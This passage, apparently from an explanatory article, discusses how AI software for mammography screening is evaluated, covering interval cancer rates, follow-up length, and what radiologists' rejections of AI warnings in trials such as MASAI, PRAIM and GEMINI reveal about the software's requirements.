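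In PRAIM, more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. Its detection rate was 1.4 per 1,000 with the software and 0.8 without. Finding these cells early may prevent some invasive cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues say only follow-up will show how many.

The number of interval cancers is also a proxy, though a better one than agreement. It doesn't measure the harm of unnecessary treatment. A programme could also reduce it by recalling nearly everyone, so it has to be read alongside the number of false alarms. In MASAI, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the software didn't achieve its result that way.

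Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. They sorted the cancers into those a reader had missed, those that had shown only minimal signs, and those that were not visible. Better reading can't help with the last group, though more frequent screening or a different kind of scan might.

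The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. MASAI counted interval cancers for up to two years, while Warren and colleagues counted every cancer within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. Two human readers had a sensitivity of 74% by the Swedish method and 48% by the British one, but the difference is very little evidence of who reads mammograms better.

A single hospital would struggle to run this test. At MASAI's control rate, a service that screens 20,000 women would expect about 35 interval cancers. A 12% fall would mean about four fewer, a difference that random variation from year to year would easily hide.

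Deaths from breast cancer would be the most direct evidence, but they take much longer to measure. MASAI stopped recruiting only in December 2022. By the time a trial could show fewer deaths, hospitals would probably be using different software. Vara, for example, updated its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months.

Researchers can also design a use of software around outcomes from the start. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which studied women with normal mammograms whom software had rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. Agreement with the readers would have been useless as a test, since they had called all of these mammograms normal. But MRI can also add to overdiagnosis, so this result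 needs the same long follow-up.

### What radiologists' rejections reveal

When a radiologist rejects a warning from the software, somebody can record the disagreement and look for patterns. GEMINI did this in unusual detail. The software flagged 1,345 women whom normal double reading had not recalled, and two or three senior readers reviewed each case. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. For the other 1,290, the recorded reasons included:

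| Reason for not recalling | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No notable change since the earlier mammogram | 53.6% |
| Harmless features in the marked area | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| A scar or other change from surgery | 2.6% |

A single rejection shows only that a reader thought the software's answer was wrong. More than half of the rejections had the same explanation, which points to a fault in the requirement. The software had to judge one set of images, while the readers were judging whether anything had changed since earlier images. Retraining the software on more single mammograms might reduce its confusion over blood vessels, but it still couldn't check for changes. De Vries and colleagues suggest letting it use earlier images.

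The written reasons were useful because a "reject" button alone would have recorded 1,290 disagreements and left the developer to guess why they occurred. Even with a written reason, a rejection doesn't prove that the software was wrong, and three-year follow-up data for the Aberdeen women aren't yet available.

PRAIM has the same gap. Its software showed an alert after a radiologist had read a mammogram as normal if the software had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also for cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

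A developer who can't wait might treat each rejection as a correction and retrain the software on it. That would restore the original requirement that the software match what people do. In Warren and colleagues' study, it would have trained the software to classify as healthy 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, including many of the early cases where the software could have helped most.

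Everyday practice lags behind these studies. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports a discussion at that year's European Congress of Radiology about a pilot project that would let radiologists reject AI findings in their image viewer. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, stressed that somebody has to check the rejections. Some radiologists worried that others could use a recorded disagreement against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and consultant, estimated that users see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports, but said that very few people publish them and that busy radiologists won't search for a vendor's email address.

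Harvey suggested looking at trends in disagreement. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the software, the software has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it doesn't establish who is right, since Warren and colleagues' arbitrators rejected most of the early warnings that later proved correct.

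Frequent agreement with the software can also be a warning sign. In Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler, a chief medical AI officer, says she speaks to any radiologist who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool known to be 95% accurate. At least four of the 99 accepted results are probably wrong, though the acceptance rate doesn't show which ones.

Some faults in the requirement never produce a rejection. If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, there is nothing to reject. If the software flags a harmless cancer, the radiologist agrees and the biopsy confirms it, the log records a success. A hospital that asked for software to find cancers, when it wanted to find those that would do harm, would not discover the mistake from this feedback.

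It also helps to state what the software is for. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, list vague definitions of intended use among the causes of failure and note that many manufacturers still don't publish theirs. Without a clear, published definition, a radiologist who rejects a warning about a tiny, slow-growing lesion can't tell whether the software has made a mistake or is working as its developers intended.
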